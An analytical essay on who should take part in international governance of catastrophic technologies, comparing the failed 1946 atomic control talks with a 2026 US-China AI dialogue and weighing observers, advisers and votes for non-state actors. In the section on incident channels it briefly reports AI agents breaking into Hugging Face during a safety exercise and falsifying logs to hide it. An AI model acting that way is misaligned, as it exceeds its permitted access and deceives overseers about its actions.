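# Who takes part in the international governance of potentially catastrophic technologies

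## International control of dangerous technology and the people with a stake in it

A catastrophic technology is one whose misuse, accident or loss of control could kill or harm people on the scale of whole countries or more. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and many researchers now also include engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some definitions set a fixed threshold. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) counts a risk as globally catastrophic if it could plausibly lead to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Since the 1940s, governments have tried to bring such technologies under common rules. In that decade the idea was called "international control", which meant placing a dangerous technology under binding international rules or an international authority.

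Only governments make treaties, but they rarely have everything a treaty needs. Scientists may be the only people who understand the technology, a company may own it, and the people it would kill may live in a country with no say over it. All of them are stakeholders, meaning people or bodies that control the technology, know how it works, must carry out the rules governing it or would bear its harms. A process is multilateral when governments alone decide, and multistakeholder when they decide together with non-state actors, which are participants other than governments or organisations of governments.

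### Why some technologies call for international rules

The case for governing a dangerous technology internationally arises when its harm crosses borders and when each country or company gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do. A state can regulate its own mines and dams, however dangerous they are. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that governance below the level of the state fails once the private reward for a harmful act outweighs the disapproval it brings. They think national standards do better but weaken when countries are in a race to the bottom.

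Dangerous technologies are also harder to control when they have beneficial uses. Governments can outlaw a weapon that has no other use, but atomic energy was expected to provide electricity and new medicines as well as bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the planners of the 1940s therefore rejected a plain ban and looked for a scheme that would limit the danger while allowing the benefits.

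Any scheme for international control involves six kinds of work. Someone has to set the agenda by persuading governments that they share a problem. Negotiators draft terms, and whoever holds a vote decides on them. Laboratories, factories and ministries carry out the rules. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that the parties keep the agreement, and enforcement means responding to a party that breaks it.

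Treaties on dangerous technologies differ widely in their resources and in how they verify compliance. In Rhodes and Kemp's survey, most of which dates from 2019, the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff, a budget of around €70 million and the means to carry out inspections. The treaty against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no verification. Rhodes and Kemp add that research institutes and science academies do some of the scientific review that this unit cannot, though their work can lack the legitimacy of a formal process. Non-state actors may therefore already be doing some of the work of governance, even where their formal role is undecided.

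### The attempt to control atomic energy

Physicists put the atomic bomb on the diplomatic agenda. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, a year before the bombing of Hiroshima. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to start negotiating. Zaidi and Dafoe write that American scientists had formed organisations to campaign for international control by the end of 1945.

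The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow in December 1945 to propose a United Nations commission, and the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. The founding resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, gave a seat to each state on the Security Council and one to Canada. The Assembly asked the Commission for proposals on exchanging basic science, controlling atomic energy to keep its use peaceful, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and establishing safeguards such as inspection. Each delegate could bring whatever assistance he wanted, but the resolution provided no other role for outside experts except a job on the Commission's staff.

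At Soviet insistence, the Commission answered to the Security Council on matters of security. The US Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, explains that this mattered because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, while most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

The American delegate was Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier. He started from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a small panel including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted that spring, and made important changes to it. In his speech of 14 June, now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, inspect and license the rest, and hold the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. This was meant to make inspection easier.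 If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors could treat anyone else running one as a warning, without having to work out what the owner intended.

Two further terms caused most of the disagreement. Baruch wanted penalties that no great power could veto, arguing that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. He also wanted the United States to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have given up secrets before the United States gave up much, and the United States could have withdrawn midway without losing much.

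Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed the order. He restated its terms two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The parties would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and to destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish violators. The veto would stay. Gromyko denied that this left enforcement to each state alone. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he told a closed committee in July 1946 that the Security Council could impose sanctions, and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

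Each plan ordered its steps in a way that put the other side at risk. Baruch's plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection while only the United States had atomic bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy those bombs before anyone had a tested way to detect violations.

On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted its report, which followed the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) lists the ten states as the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Kihss's report and a cable that the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening both place the vote in the Commission on the 30th. Zaidi and Dafoe later mistakenly placed it in the Security Council, and the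 Department of Energy misdated it to 31 December.

It is harder to say how close the two sides were. Kihss called the veto over punishments the only major point of difference, and Gromyko did accept that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority. But the Australian cable records that he also objected to placing the control system outside the Security Council and argued that a ban should have come first, which was the original quarrel. The report then went to the Council, where the Soviet Union was ready to veto it, so the abstention amounted to a refusal. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, according to a chronology published by ICAAD, a human-rights group. Ten months later President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion.

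The evidence doesn't support blaming the Baruch Plan's failure on the fact that only governments negotiated it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, since by mid-1946 the US government had lost whatever hope it had and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet papers gathered in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Including more scientists would hardly have changed that. The episode isn't evidence against including them either, since nobody tried it at the vote.

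Private interests affected the plan even though no company had a seat. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had given all mining and refining to the international authority. Baruch returned much of this work to private industry, and Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have done so partly to protect the industry's independence. Gromyko attacked the plan in 1948, telling the UN Security Council that it would create an international trust under the command of American monopolies.

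### Where advanced AI differs

States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies build most advanced AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to go on advancing the science whatever governments do. This difference matters most in choosing who takes part. The American government could offer to give up its bombs and plants in 1946 because it owned them, but a government that made the same offer about AI would be offering other people's property. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, would have to carry out much of any agreement, and much of the inspection would have to happen on their premises. Their participation is therefore indispensable, but they have a conflict of interest because they stand to lose money if the rules are strict.

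Secrecy also works differently for AI than it did for the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, kept its work tightly compartmentalized, and the state decided who could know what. Zaidi and Dafoe described AI in 2021 as far more open and international. That description now needs qualifying, because *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, includes proposals to guard the weights of advanced models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a trained system work, and releasing them would spread the capability itself, a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. When a developer keeps its weights private, outsiders who want to examine them have to ask the company before asking any government ministry.

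AI has also spread much further. The states then building bombs all had seats on a twelve-member commission. AI is already used across the world economy and has lower barriers to entry, so more governments and firms could undo an agreement by staying out of it, and many more people have some stake in its terms.

Verification may be the hardest problem. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, and bomb-making depends on materials that inspectors can count. People can copy and hide software, so Baruch's idea that an unauthorised plant would be conspicuous does not apply to it. Several researchers whom Hatz reviews therefore focus on the specialised chips that AI runs on, because these are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. One of them, Baker, thinks this could make verification no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed before. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more doubtful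 and warn that some obstacles may have no technical solution. If the chip approach is right, the list of participants should include chip makers, who were not on it in 1946.

Who takes part also depends on the kind of agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three: a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, verified limits on development, and an international monopoly of the sort the early nuclear planners favoured. They think it is too soon to say which is most feasible for AI. Non-proliferation needs the consent of the states that would go without the technology, verified limits need companies that will accept inspection, and a monopoly would take the most dangerous work away from those companies entirely.

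### Whether the nuclear comparison is any use

Some critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. After Hiroshima, by contrast, it was clear that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Many who have studied the idea of an "IAEA for AI", a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake.

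Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison, because nuclear history provides a vocabulary for rivalry between great powers, warnings about what fails, and evidence that governments have seriously discussed radical proposals. None of these uses requires AI to resemble a bomb. The defence seems right as far as it goes, but Hatz included only works that drew recommendations for AI from a nuclear case or theory, so the evidence is unlikely to include people who think the comparison is worthless.

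The comparison is weakest on the question of who takes part, because private ownership changes who has to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the 1940s are a single case, which one large shock could have turned another way, and they advise studying how people formed beliefs and made decisions more than the outcome. Studied this way, the episode is still useful for understanding scientists, secrecy and suspicion between rivals, but it is little help in deciding how to include companies in governance.

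### The groups

Six groups recur in arguments over who should take part.

- Governments with the technology have the most to give up, and no agreement can restrain them without their consent.
- Governments without it share the danger, and a non-proliferation rule consists largely of their promises to abstain.
- Scientists, including engineers, know how the technology works and can often say whether a proposed rule is technically possible.
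- Companies and their staff build, own or operate the technology, and the staff may know of risks that their employer would prefer not to discuss.
- Campaigners press for rules without owning or building anything, as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons did before it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.
- Exposed populations are the people who would bear the harm or have already borne it, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

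The groups overlap, and a person's profession often doesn't show whom they represent. Baruch was a businessman, but at the United Nations he represented the United States. Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, a well-known physicist, presided over the December 1946 vote as Mexico's delegate.

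## Deciding whether to open the process beyond governments

People argue about whether to include outsiders in negotiations between governments on two grounds, which they often mix up. Some arguments are about results, meaning whether an agreement will come sooner, require more and last longer if outsiders take part. Others are about legitimacy, meaning whether the people a rule affects have good reason to accept it. If opening a negotiation delayed it by a year, that would count against opening it on grounds of results, but someone who thinks people exposed to the risk have a right to be heard could still accept the delay.

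The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the now-standard distinction between input and output legitimacy. A rule has input legitimacy when the people it governs had a part in making it, and output legitimacy when it solves their problem. A secret deal between two governments that prevented a war would have high output legitimacy but little input legitimacy. Defenders of closed talks on catastrophic technologies mostly appeal to output legitimacy, which is reasonable when failure could be irreversible. But output legitimacy is hard to observe, because the rule may not be the reason a year passed without a catastrophe.

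A process can also be partly open. Access, the formal right of a non-state actor to take part in an international body's work, ranges from receiving papers to voting. Observers fall in between. They may attend and sometimes speak or submit papers, but they may not vote. Several of the objections below are much stronger against giving non-state actors a vote than against admitting them as observers.

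### The US-China dialogue on AI

The smallest international process involves two governments. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

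China and the United States had already held a first exchange on artificial intelligence during a round of trade talks in New York that also covered tariff cuts. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the exchange, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

The only people known to have taken part are two senior economic officials and their teams. Neither the ministry's account nor UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, names the team members. A technical adviser from a company or laboratory may have been among them, but there is no sign that any non-state actor took part in its own right. UDN reported that in November officials were still working out who would attend the next round. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements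 did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

The two countries do include outsiders in other talks. A separate US-China Political Dialogue in Beijing on 12 November included people from American political parties and business, and from Chinese think tanks, universities and civil society organisations. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) described an exchange of views and mentioned no agreement, so the outsiders were apparently taking part in a meeting where governments made no commitments.

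Bessent wanted the November round to cover sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN gave the date as 27 November, without naming an official as its source. On 24 November, before the round had taken place, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By then, the exchange due by November had produced no public result beyond the preparations for it.

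Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese version was more general. Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also recalled that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands. The Shenzhen understanding came from a leaders' meeting and not from the dialogue, but it was reached just as privately.

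### What outsiders know, and what they might leak

The physicists who lobbied for international control in 1945 relied on an argument about knowledge that the political scientist Peter Haas later generalized. The argument is that a rule on a technical matter works only if the people who write it understand the technology. Some of that understanding exists only outside government, and officials can't easily get it second-hand, so they should bring the people who have it into the process.

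The claim about second-hand knowledge is the weak one, because a government can hire scientists, commission a report or order a company to hand over data without giving anyone a seat. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel got Oppenheimer's help this way. The claim is more convincing when the technology changes faster than officials can ask questions about it.

Governments may need outside experts to help them handle AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. VOA cited a recent example, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Officials setting a threshold for alerts need to know what a company can detect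 when its own system is falsifying the logs, and engineers who have investigated such a case are the most likely to know.

Triolo proposes something more modest than opening the talks. Each government would require its companies to report serious incidents, and dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutes, would run the channel. If that is enough, the need for knowledge is a reason to employ experts, but not to have them take part independently. Any negotiations that governments held alone, and that produced technical clauses they later had to rewrite because nobody could apply them, would help show whether it is enough. The case for opening the talks is strong if outsiders had warned of the fault and the governments' own advisers had missed it, but outsiders added little if the advisers had caught it too.

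General Groves, who compartmentalised the wartime bomb project, would have argued instead for involving as few people as possible. Talks about a dangerous technology involve information that could help someone build it or attack it. Each extra person who has that information makes a leak more likely, and a leak is irreversible. Triolo similarly thinks the incident channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

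Whether someone works for a government is a poor guide to whether they can keep a secret. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb's design, was a physicist with official clearance at Los Alamos. Negotiators can limit leaks by giving each person, whether an official or an outsider, only the information their task requires. Most of the business of a treaty, such as who must report what and how quickly, doesn't require anyone to see a design. In AI, many of the secrets also originate with companies. Excluding a developer from negotiations doesn't protect its model weights, because the developer already has them, and it may well worry more about what officials will do with them.

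The objection still holds for some documents, such as descriptions of unfixed flaws. Whether it holds for whole negotiations depends on where past leaks came from. Groves's position would be right if outsiders admitted under confidentiality rules leaked more often per person than officials with the same papers. Comparing total leaks would be misleading if more people in one group had access.

### Compliance and capture

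Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her studies of shared resources, found that arrangements for managing fisheries and irrigation tended to last longer when the users could help to change the rules. From this, advocates of participation argue more broadly that the people who must carry out a rule should help to write it, because the rule is useless unless they carry it out, and they are more willing to do so if they helped to write it. For weapons treaties, the usual example is the chemical industry's part in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

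Ostrom's finding may not carry over to AI developers, who compete with each other in several countries, whereas farmers who share a canal see each other every day and all lose if it runs dry. If firms that took part comply well, it may also be because only willing firms joined, or because the firms helped write a rule that required little of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom likewise argued that compliance with treaties is often high because states promised only slightly more than they would have done anyway.

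A fair test would compare firms that helped draft a rule with firms that were subject to the same rule but didn't help draft it, and would measure how much the rule made each firm change. High compliance would support the argument if the rule required large changes, but it would support the critics just as strongly if the rule required only small ones.

Those critics fear capture, in which rules are bent to serve those they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of it. By this reasoning, a company should be kept out of the negotiation because it gains from a weak rule, knows more about its own business than any regulator does, and could use that knowledge to weaken the rule.

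Supporters of participation can answer that a company without a seat will still have influence. No company sat on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, yet Baruch's plan still returned much of the mining and refining to private industry, for reasons that remain uncertain. If the mining companies had submitted their requests in writing, the other delegations would have known what they asked for, and historians would know today. Something similar applies to the US-China talks. Bessent argued in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI laboratories to keep their lead. Whatever his reasons, that position suits the laboratories, and a Treasury Secretary can argue for it in closed talks without them present.

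This reply only partly works. A formal role adds to private lobbying rather than replacing it, so a company might keep its private conversations with ministers and gain a public platform as well. The reply also supports written submissions and a non-voting seat much better than it supports giving companies any power to decide. Researchers could settle this empirical dispute by comparing successive drafts with what companies had requested, to see whether the terms moved further towards those requests in open processes than in closed ones. Closed processes seldom publish their drafts, so researchers may have to wait for archives to open before they can study that side of the comparison.

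With AI developers, a negotiator can't get the benefit of better compliance without some of the risk of capture.

### Small numbers, private concessions and public promises

Moisés Naím, a journalist and former Venezuelan minister, made a well-known case for what he called minilateralism, which means bringing together the smallest number of countries that can solve a problem. Adding parties whose agreement is necessary slows the talks, because each one can hold them up or demand something in return. It also weakens the agreement, because the parties want different things, and a text that all of them accept will contain little that the least willing dislikes.

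It's hard to dispute that agreement becomes more difficult when more parties must consent, but observers don't have to consent. They can take up time, and governments may make speeches aimed at them, but they can't block a text. The objection to adding participants is therefore strongest when the new participants would have a vote.

Having few participants doesn't guarantee a strong agreement either. The US-China dialogue has two parties and no known outside participants, and it has so far produced plans for further talks and an alert channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. He cited the competition over AI, in which China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. On 16 November, three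 days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen said progress on farm trade was relatively easy compared with AI and chip controls. The subject and the rivalry between the parties seem to have limited what they could agree on, much as they stood in the way of any agreement in 1946.

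The closed channel does better on speed. According to UDN, the first exchange and the agreement to create an alert channel both came in September. Judging this more fully would require comparing similar negotiations, counting votes and observers separately. If talks with many observers and few votes took as long as talks with many votes, or produced equally weak terms, Naím's argument would apply to observers too.

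Another argument for closed talks is that leaders avoid making hard concessions in public because these look like weakness at home. The political scientist David Stasavage showed why negotiators may take stubborn positions when the public is watching, to prove their loyalty to the people they represent. Ending a dangerous rivalry requires hard concessions, so great powers should make them in private.

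People who argue for confidential talks between governments often cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy publicly offered a pledge not to invade Cuba, but he promised privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey because he thought he could not be seen to trade them away. The argument is very hard to rebut when a crisis lasts only days and two leaders could start a nuclear war.

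More delegations in those thirteen days would have added risk and offered little in return.

Most negotiations on dangerous technologies last for years, though, and for these the best reply to the argument for secrecy is that leaders need privacy only while they bargain. They can consult outsiders beforehand and publish the result afterwards. Private bargaining can also trade away the interests of someone who is absent. Kennedy promised to remove missiles from Turkey and hid the promise from the Turkish government. Neither side in the US-China dialogue has disclosed a hard concession, and if either made one privately, only the archives will show it. Archives are also the right place to test the general claim that privacy makes concessions possible, by looking for concessions that leaders refused in public, made in private and still honoured after the public found out.

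Building on the work of the political scientist James Fearon, supporters of opening the process argue that letting outsiders follow a negotiation makes promises harder to abandon. Leaders who go back on a public commitment lose support among voters or allies, and outsiders who follow the negotiation can spot a broken promise and publicise it.

The Shenzhen understanding shows what can go wrong without publicity. The American account includes a limit on major military operations that is missing from the Chinese account. Anyone who later accused China of breaking that limit would first have to prove that China had accepted it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had publicly explained how it would monitor compliance. A joint published text would have solved much of this, but the two governments could have published one without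 admitting anyone else to the talks. The need for publicity is therefore a better argument for publishing documents than for opening meetings. Still, outsiders who attend the talks would know what the drafters meant by a phrase and could recognise an evasion.

Some scholars doubt that the penalty for breaking a public promise is large. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that leaders tend to avoid clear commitments, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent with what leaders said earlier. The penalty is probably smaller where the press can't criticise the government. Researchers could measure it by comparing how much support leaders lost after breaking promises made before witnesses with how much they lost after breaking private promises that later came out.

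The arguments for private concessions and for publicity could both be right, because leaders can make a promise more easily in private, and others can more easily hold them to it once it is public.

### Who has a claim to a say

Unlike the arguments so far, the all-affected principle would still support wider participation if participation turned out to make no difference to results. The American political scientist Robert Dahl stated it as a rule of democracy that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Applied to dangerous technologies, the principle gives people a claim to a say in decisions that affect their vital interests. Agreements on these technologies affect the survival of people far outside the governments that negotiate them, so those people have a claim to a say.

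It is hard to determine who will be affected by a decision. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this depends on what is decided, which depends partly on who decides. The only way he saw to avoid this circularity was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most questions means nearly everybody. This is clearly true of catastrophic technologies, since an engineered pandemic could reach anyone alive and would also affect people not yet born. The principle of including everyone affected therefore does not help in choosing who attends a meeting.

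Philosophers have proposed two repairs. One gives a say only to those whom a rule would bind. An AI treaty would bind governments and developers, so the people whom a failure would kill would have no claim to a say. The other, which Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have defended, gives people influence in proportion to their stake. This fits better because it gives more weight to a community beside a test site, or to a country likely to be an early target, while still giving some to everyone else affected. Someone would still have to judge the size of each stake.

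Governments can object that they already represent their people. That is a good answer when a government takes part and speaks for its exposed citizens, but not when it ignores them or is absent. The US-China dialogue leaves out every other country. When a journalist asked whether it would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The obvious remedy for people in the absent countries is to admit their governments, which supports a wider multilateral process more directly than a multistakeholder one.

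Evidence cannot settle whether people have a right to take part. But the objection that governments already represent their people is partly a factual claim, and one can check that part by comparing what exposed communities have asked for with what their delegations said.

If governments fail that check, someone else has to speak, which raises the objection that unelected groups do not answer to the public. Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, made this objection to the campaigners who helped bring about the ban on landmines. On this view, campaign groups and companies should have no power over public rules, because campaign groups answer to their members and donors, and companies to their shareholders, rather than to the public.

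Observers can speak but have no power to decide, and delegates may ignore everything they say. This is a better answer to the objection that observers are unelected than pointing out that many governments are unelected too, because a government at least has to carry out what it signs. The argument is convincing as long as observers really are limited to speaking and poorer groups get a hearing alongside well-funded ones. It is less convincing if an observer claims to speak for millions of people. Then it is fair to ask whether those people can instruct the group or replace its leaders, and who funds it. An association of survivors that elects its officers can give a good answer, but some professional campaign organisations can't, and they would do better to present themselves as experts or advocates than as representatives.

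The last objection is legal. Under the traditional view of international law, only states and their organisations can make treaties, so only they belong in a process meant to produce one. The premise is roughly correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because others can help draft a treaty and carry it out without being the ones who consent to it. At the International Labour Organization, delegates of employers and workers vote alongside governments on the text of labour conventions, which then bind only the states that ratify them. International law therefore allows participants from outside government even to vote on a treaty's text.

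The objection is right only in that participation can't replace a government's consent, and the failure of 1946 shows how much that consent matters. The reverse problem, in which a government consents to terms it can't carry out alone, is particular to technologies in private hands. A state can promise to report AI incidents, for example, but it can't keep the promise unless its companies tell it about them. For each proposed term, then, the practical question is whether a government could carry it out with its own staff and property. If it couldn't, it will need to involve the people who can by the time the rule takes effect, if not earlier.

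### When a closed start is defensible

Privacy is most useful while rival governments are finding out whether they can agree. Outside knowledge, compliance and publicity matter more once there are terms to write and carry out. It is therefore reasonable to begin with a few governments and open the process later, but only under certain conditions, because a small group could promise to admit others and then settle everything important before doing so.

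Governments should close talks to outsiders only for a reason that comes from the subject and will eventually stop applying, such as an immediate danger or a rivalry so tense that neither side would speak frankly in front of others, and not for convenience. The US-China dialogue has a plausible reason of this kind.

The small group should also make rules only for itself. If two governments agree to warn each other about dangerous incidents, they take little away from anyone else, even if others would like the warnings too. But if they wrote safety standards for the whole world and then invited everyone to sign, they would be making decisions that others have a claim to share under the all-affected principle. So far, the US-China channel applies only to those two countries.

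Negotiators in closed talks still need technical advice from people whose interests they have checked. They can keep the bargaining confidential, but they should publish who is taking part and what they have agreed. The US-China dialogue does poorly by these standards. The governments have named the two leaders and a few aims, but the public doesn't know who advises them, and the two sides have described the Shenzhen understanding differently.

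Finally, the group should commit at the start to a date or event that will open the process, early enough for newcomers to change the text. Once governments have traded concessions, altering one clause can undo the rest, so those who join later can do little more than approve. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced such a date. This matters little for an alert line, but it would matter a great deal if they took up Abiri's proposal and began to negotiate what developers must do before releasing a system. Companies would have to carry out those duties, people in every country would live with the consequences, and much of the discussion would involve no secrets.

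## Deciding which groups take part and what each may do

Governments that open a process to new participants have to decide separately whom to admit and what each may do. A government might ask a company to comment on a draft without admitting it to the negotiations, or let a campaign group attend every session without any say over the text. A good start on both decisions is to ask who could carry out each term, but this identifies ministries and companies and misses the people who would die in a failure.

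### Five questions about each group

Negotiators can sort most groups by asking five questions:

- Does the group control the hazard?
- Does it have knowledge that the negotiators need and can't get otherwise?
- Will it have to carry out the rule?
- Would it bear the harm if the rule failed?
- Could it block the agreement?

The questions work better when asked about a single clause than about a whole treaty. For example, a chip maker would have to carry out a clause on records of chip sales, but would have no role in a clause on which official answers the phone after an accident.

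A group controls the hazard if its own decisions can make the danger larger or smaller. Negotiators should hear from such a group early, because otherwise they can't know what it could give up. A private group has a conflict of interest, however, which is a reason not to let it decide how strict the rule will be. Governments that own the weapons have the same conflict, but no agreement works without their consent.

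A group's knowledge justifies giving it its own role only when officials can't hire people who have that knowledge. Even then, negotiators usually need only an answer to a technical question, which the group can give without a vote. People who must carry out a rule should see the relevant clauses while there is still time to change them. For example, an engineer who will have to keep a log can tell the drafters if the log they describe would be impossible to keep, but that doesn't entitle her employer to decide what the log is for.

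Under the all-affected principle, people who would bear the harm have a claim to be heard when a rule is made. They also need a way to complain later if the rule isn't working.

The power to block is harder to deal with. A government can block an agreement by refusing to join. In 1946 the American plan won a vote by ten to none, but it failed without Soviet support. A company can lobby a parliament not to ratify, or move its work to a country outside the agreement. If governments could stop the company with an ordinary law, they need to give it a hearing but not a vote. If they couldn't, they will have to offer it something, and should do so openly. If negotiators gave a vote to every group that could cause trouble, they would be rewarding threats, mostly from rich groups. The people most exposed to a catastrophe seldom have the power to stop a treaty.

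Governments can reasonably exclude a group that profits from the hazard if they can carry out the rule without its help, as they have done with the tobacco industry in health policy. AI developers profit from the hazard, but governments can't carry out the rules without their help.

### Roles and what they cost

The roles below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Role | What the participant may do | What it costs the states |
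|---|---|---|
| Information | Read agendas, drafts and results | Privacy, since rivals and the press see positions early |
| Written consultation | Comment on a draft or answer a question | Staff time, and embarrassment if they ignore good advice |
| Observer | Attend, and sometimes speak or submit papers | Frankness in the room, and time for speeches |
| Adviser on a national delegation | Brief one government's delegates and see some of its papers | Secrecy for that government, and doubt among the others about whose interests its delegates are voicing |
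| Expert body | Answer technical questions in a joint report | The freedom to dispute inconvenient facts |
| Seat in drafting | Propose and amend wording | Control over the text and the pace |
| Vote | Help to adopt or defeat a text | The power to decide alone |
| Delegated task | Carry out part of the agreement, such as testing or record-keeping | Control over daily decisions, and dependence on whoever makes them |

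A delegated task comes last because a body that inspects plants makes decisions all year that governments may never see, whereas a vote is one among many and ends with the meeting. The order is only approximate. An expert body, such as the UN's science panel on AI, may shape a treaty more than a small country's vote does if every delegation relies on its report. An adviser's influence depends entirely on the delegate she advises.

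The International Labour Organization (ILO) uses several of these roles. Its *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) lets it consult international bodies of employers, workers, farmers and cooperatives, and lets its conference add technical experts to committees without a vote. Each delegate may bring up to two advisers for each item on the agenda. An adviser may speak only if the delegate requests it and the conference president agrees, but a delegate can appoint an adviser as a deputy, who may then speak and vote.

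Giving groups a weaker role, such as observer status, can make their influence harder to see. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Durkee argues that the rules on access to international bodies let businesses and campaign groups lobby informally but give them no part in governance. If so, observer status is valuable mainly for corridor conversations that other delegations can't hear. Durkee sets out two ways to regulate this lobbying. One copies the registration and disclosure rules of national lobbying laws, which Durkee considers flawed but the best available. The other follows the multistakeholder model of recent public-private partnerships.

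Participants rarely give up a right willingly, so governments that aren't sure how much a group should be allowed to do can give it a weaker role at first and set a date to review the decision.

### Votes at the ILO

Employers and workers have taken part in the ILO alongside governments since 1919. La Hovary (2015) notes that many people considered this revolutionary because it gave both groups an active part in everything the organisation does. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. If a government names only one of the two non-government delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote, which stops governments from sending only the side they prefer. Adopting a convention requires two thirds of the votes cast.

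The ILO has 187 member states, so a full conference would have 748 votes and a convention would need 499 to pass. Governments would have 374 votes, half of the total. Even if they all agreed, they would need another 125, about a third of the votes that employers and workers hold. Employers would have 187 votes, a quarter of the total. Defeating a convention would take more than a third of the votes cast, or 250, so employers would need another 63, which they could get from both delegates of 32 governments.

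Employers and workers together could defeat any proposal, or pass a convention with the support of only 125 government delegates, even if the other two thirds opposed it. Governments can accept this because they needn't ratify the result, so a government that loses the vote loses only control over the text. If a convention is rejected, members who support it may still agree to it among themselves.

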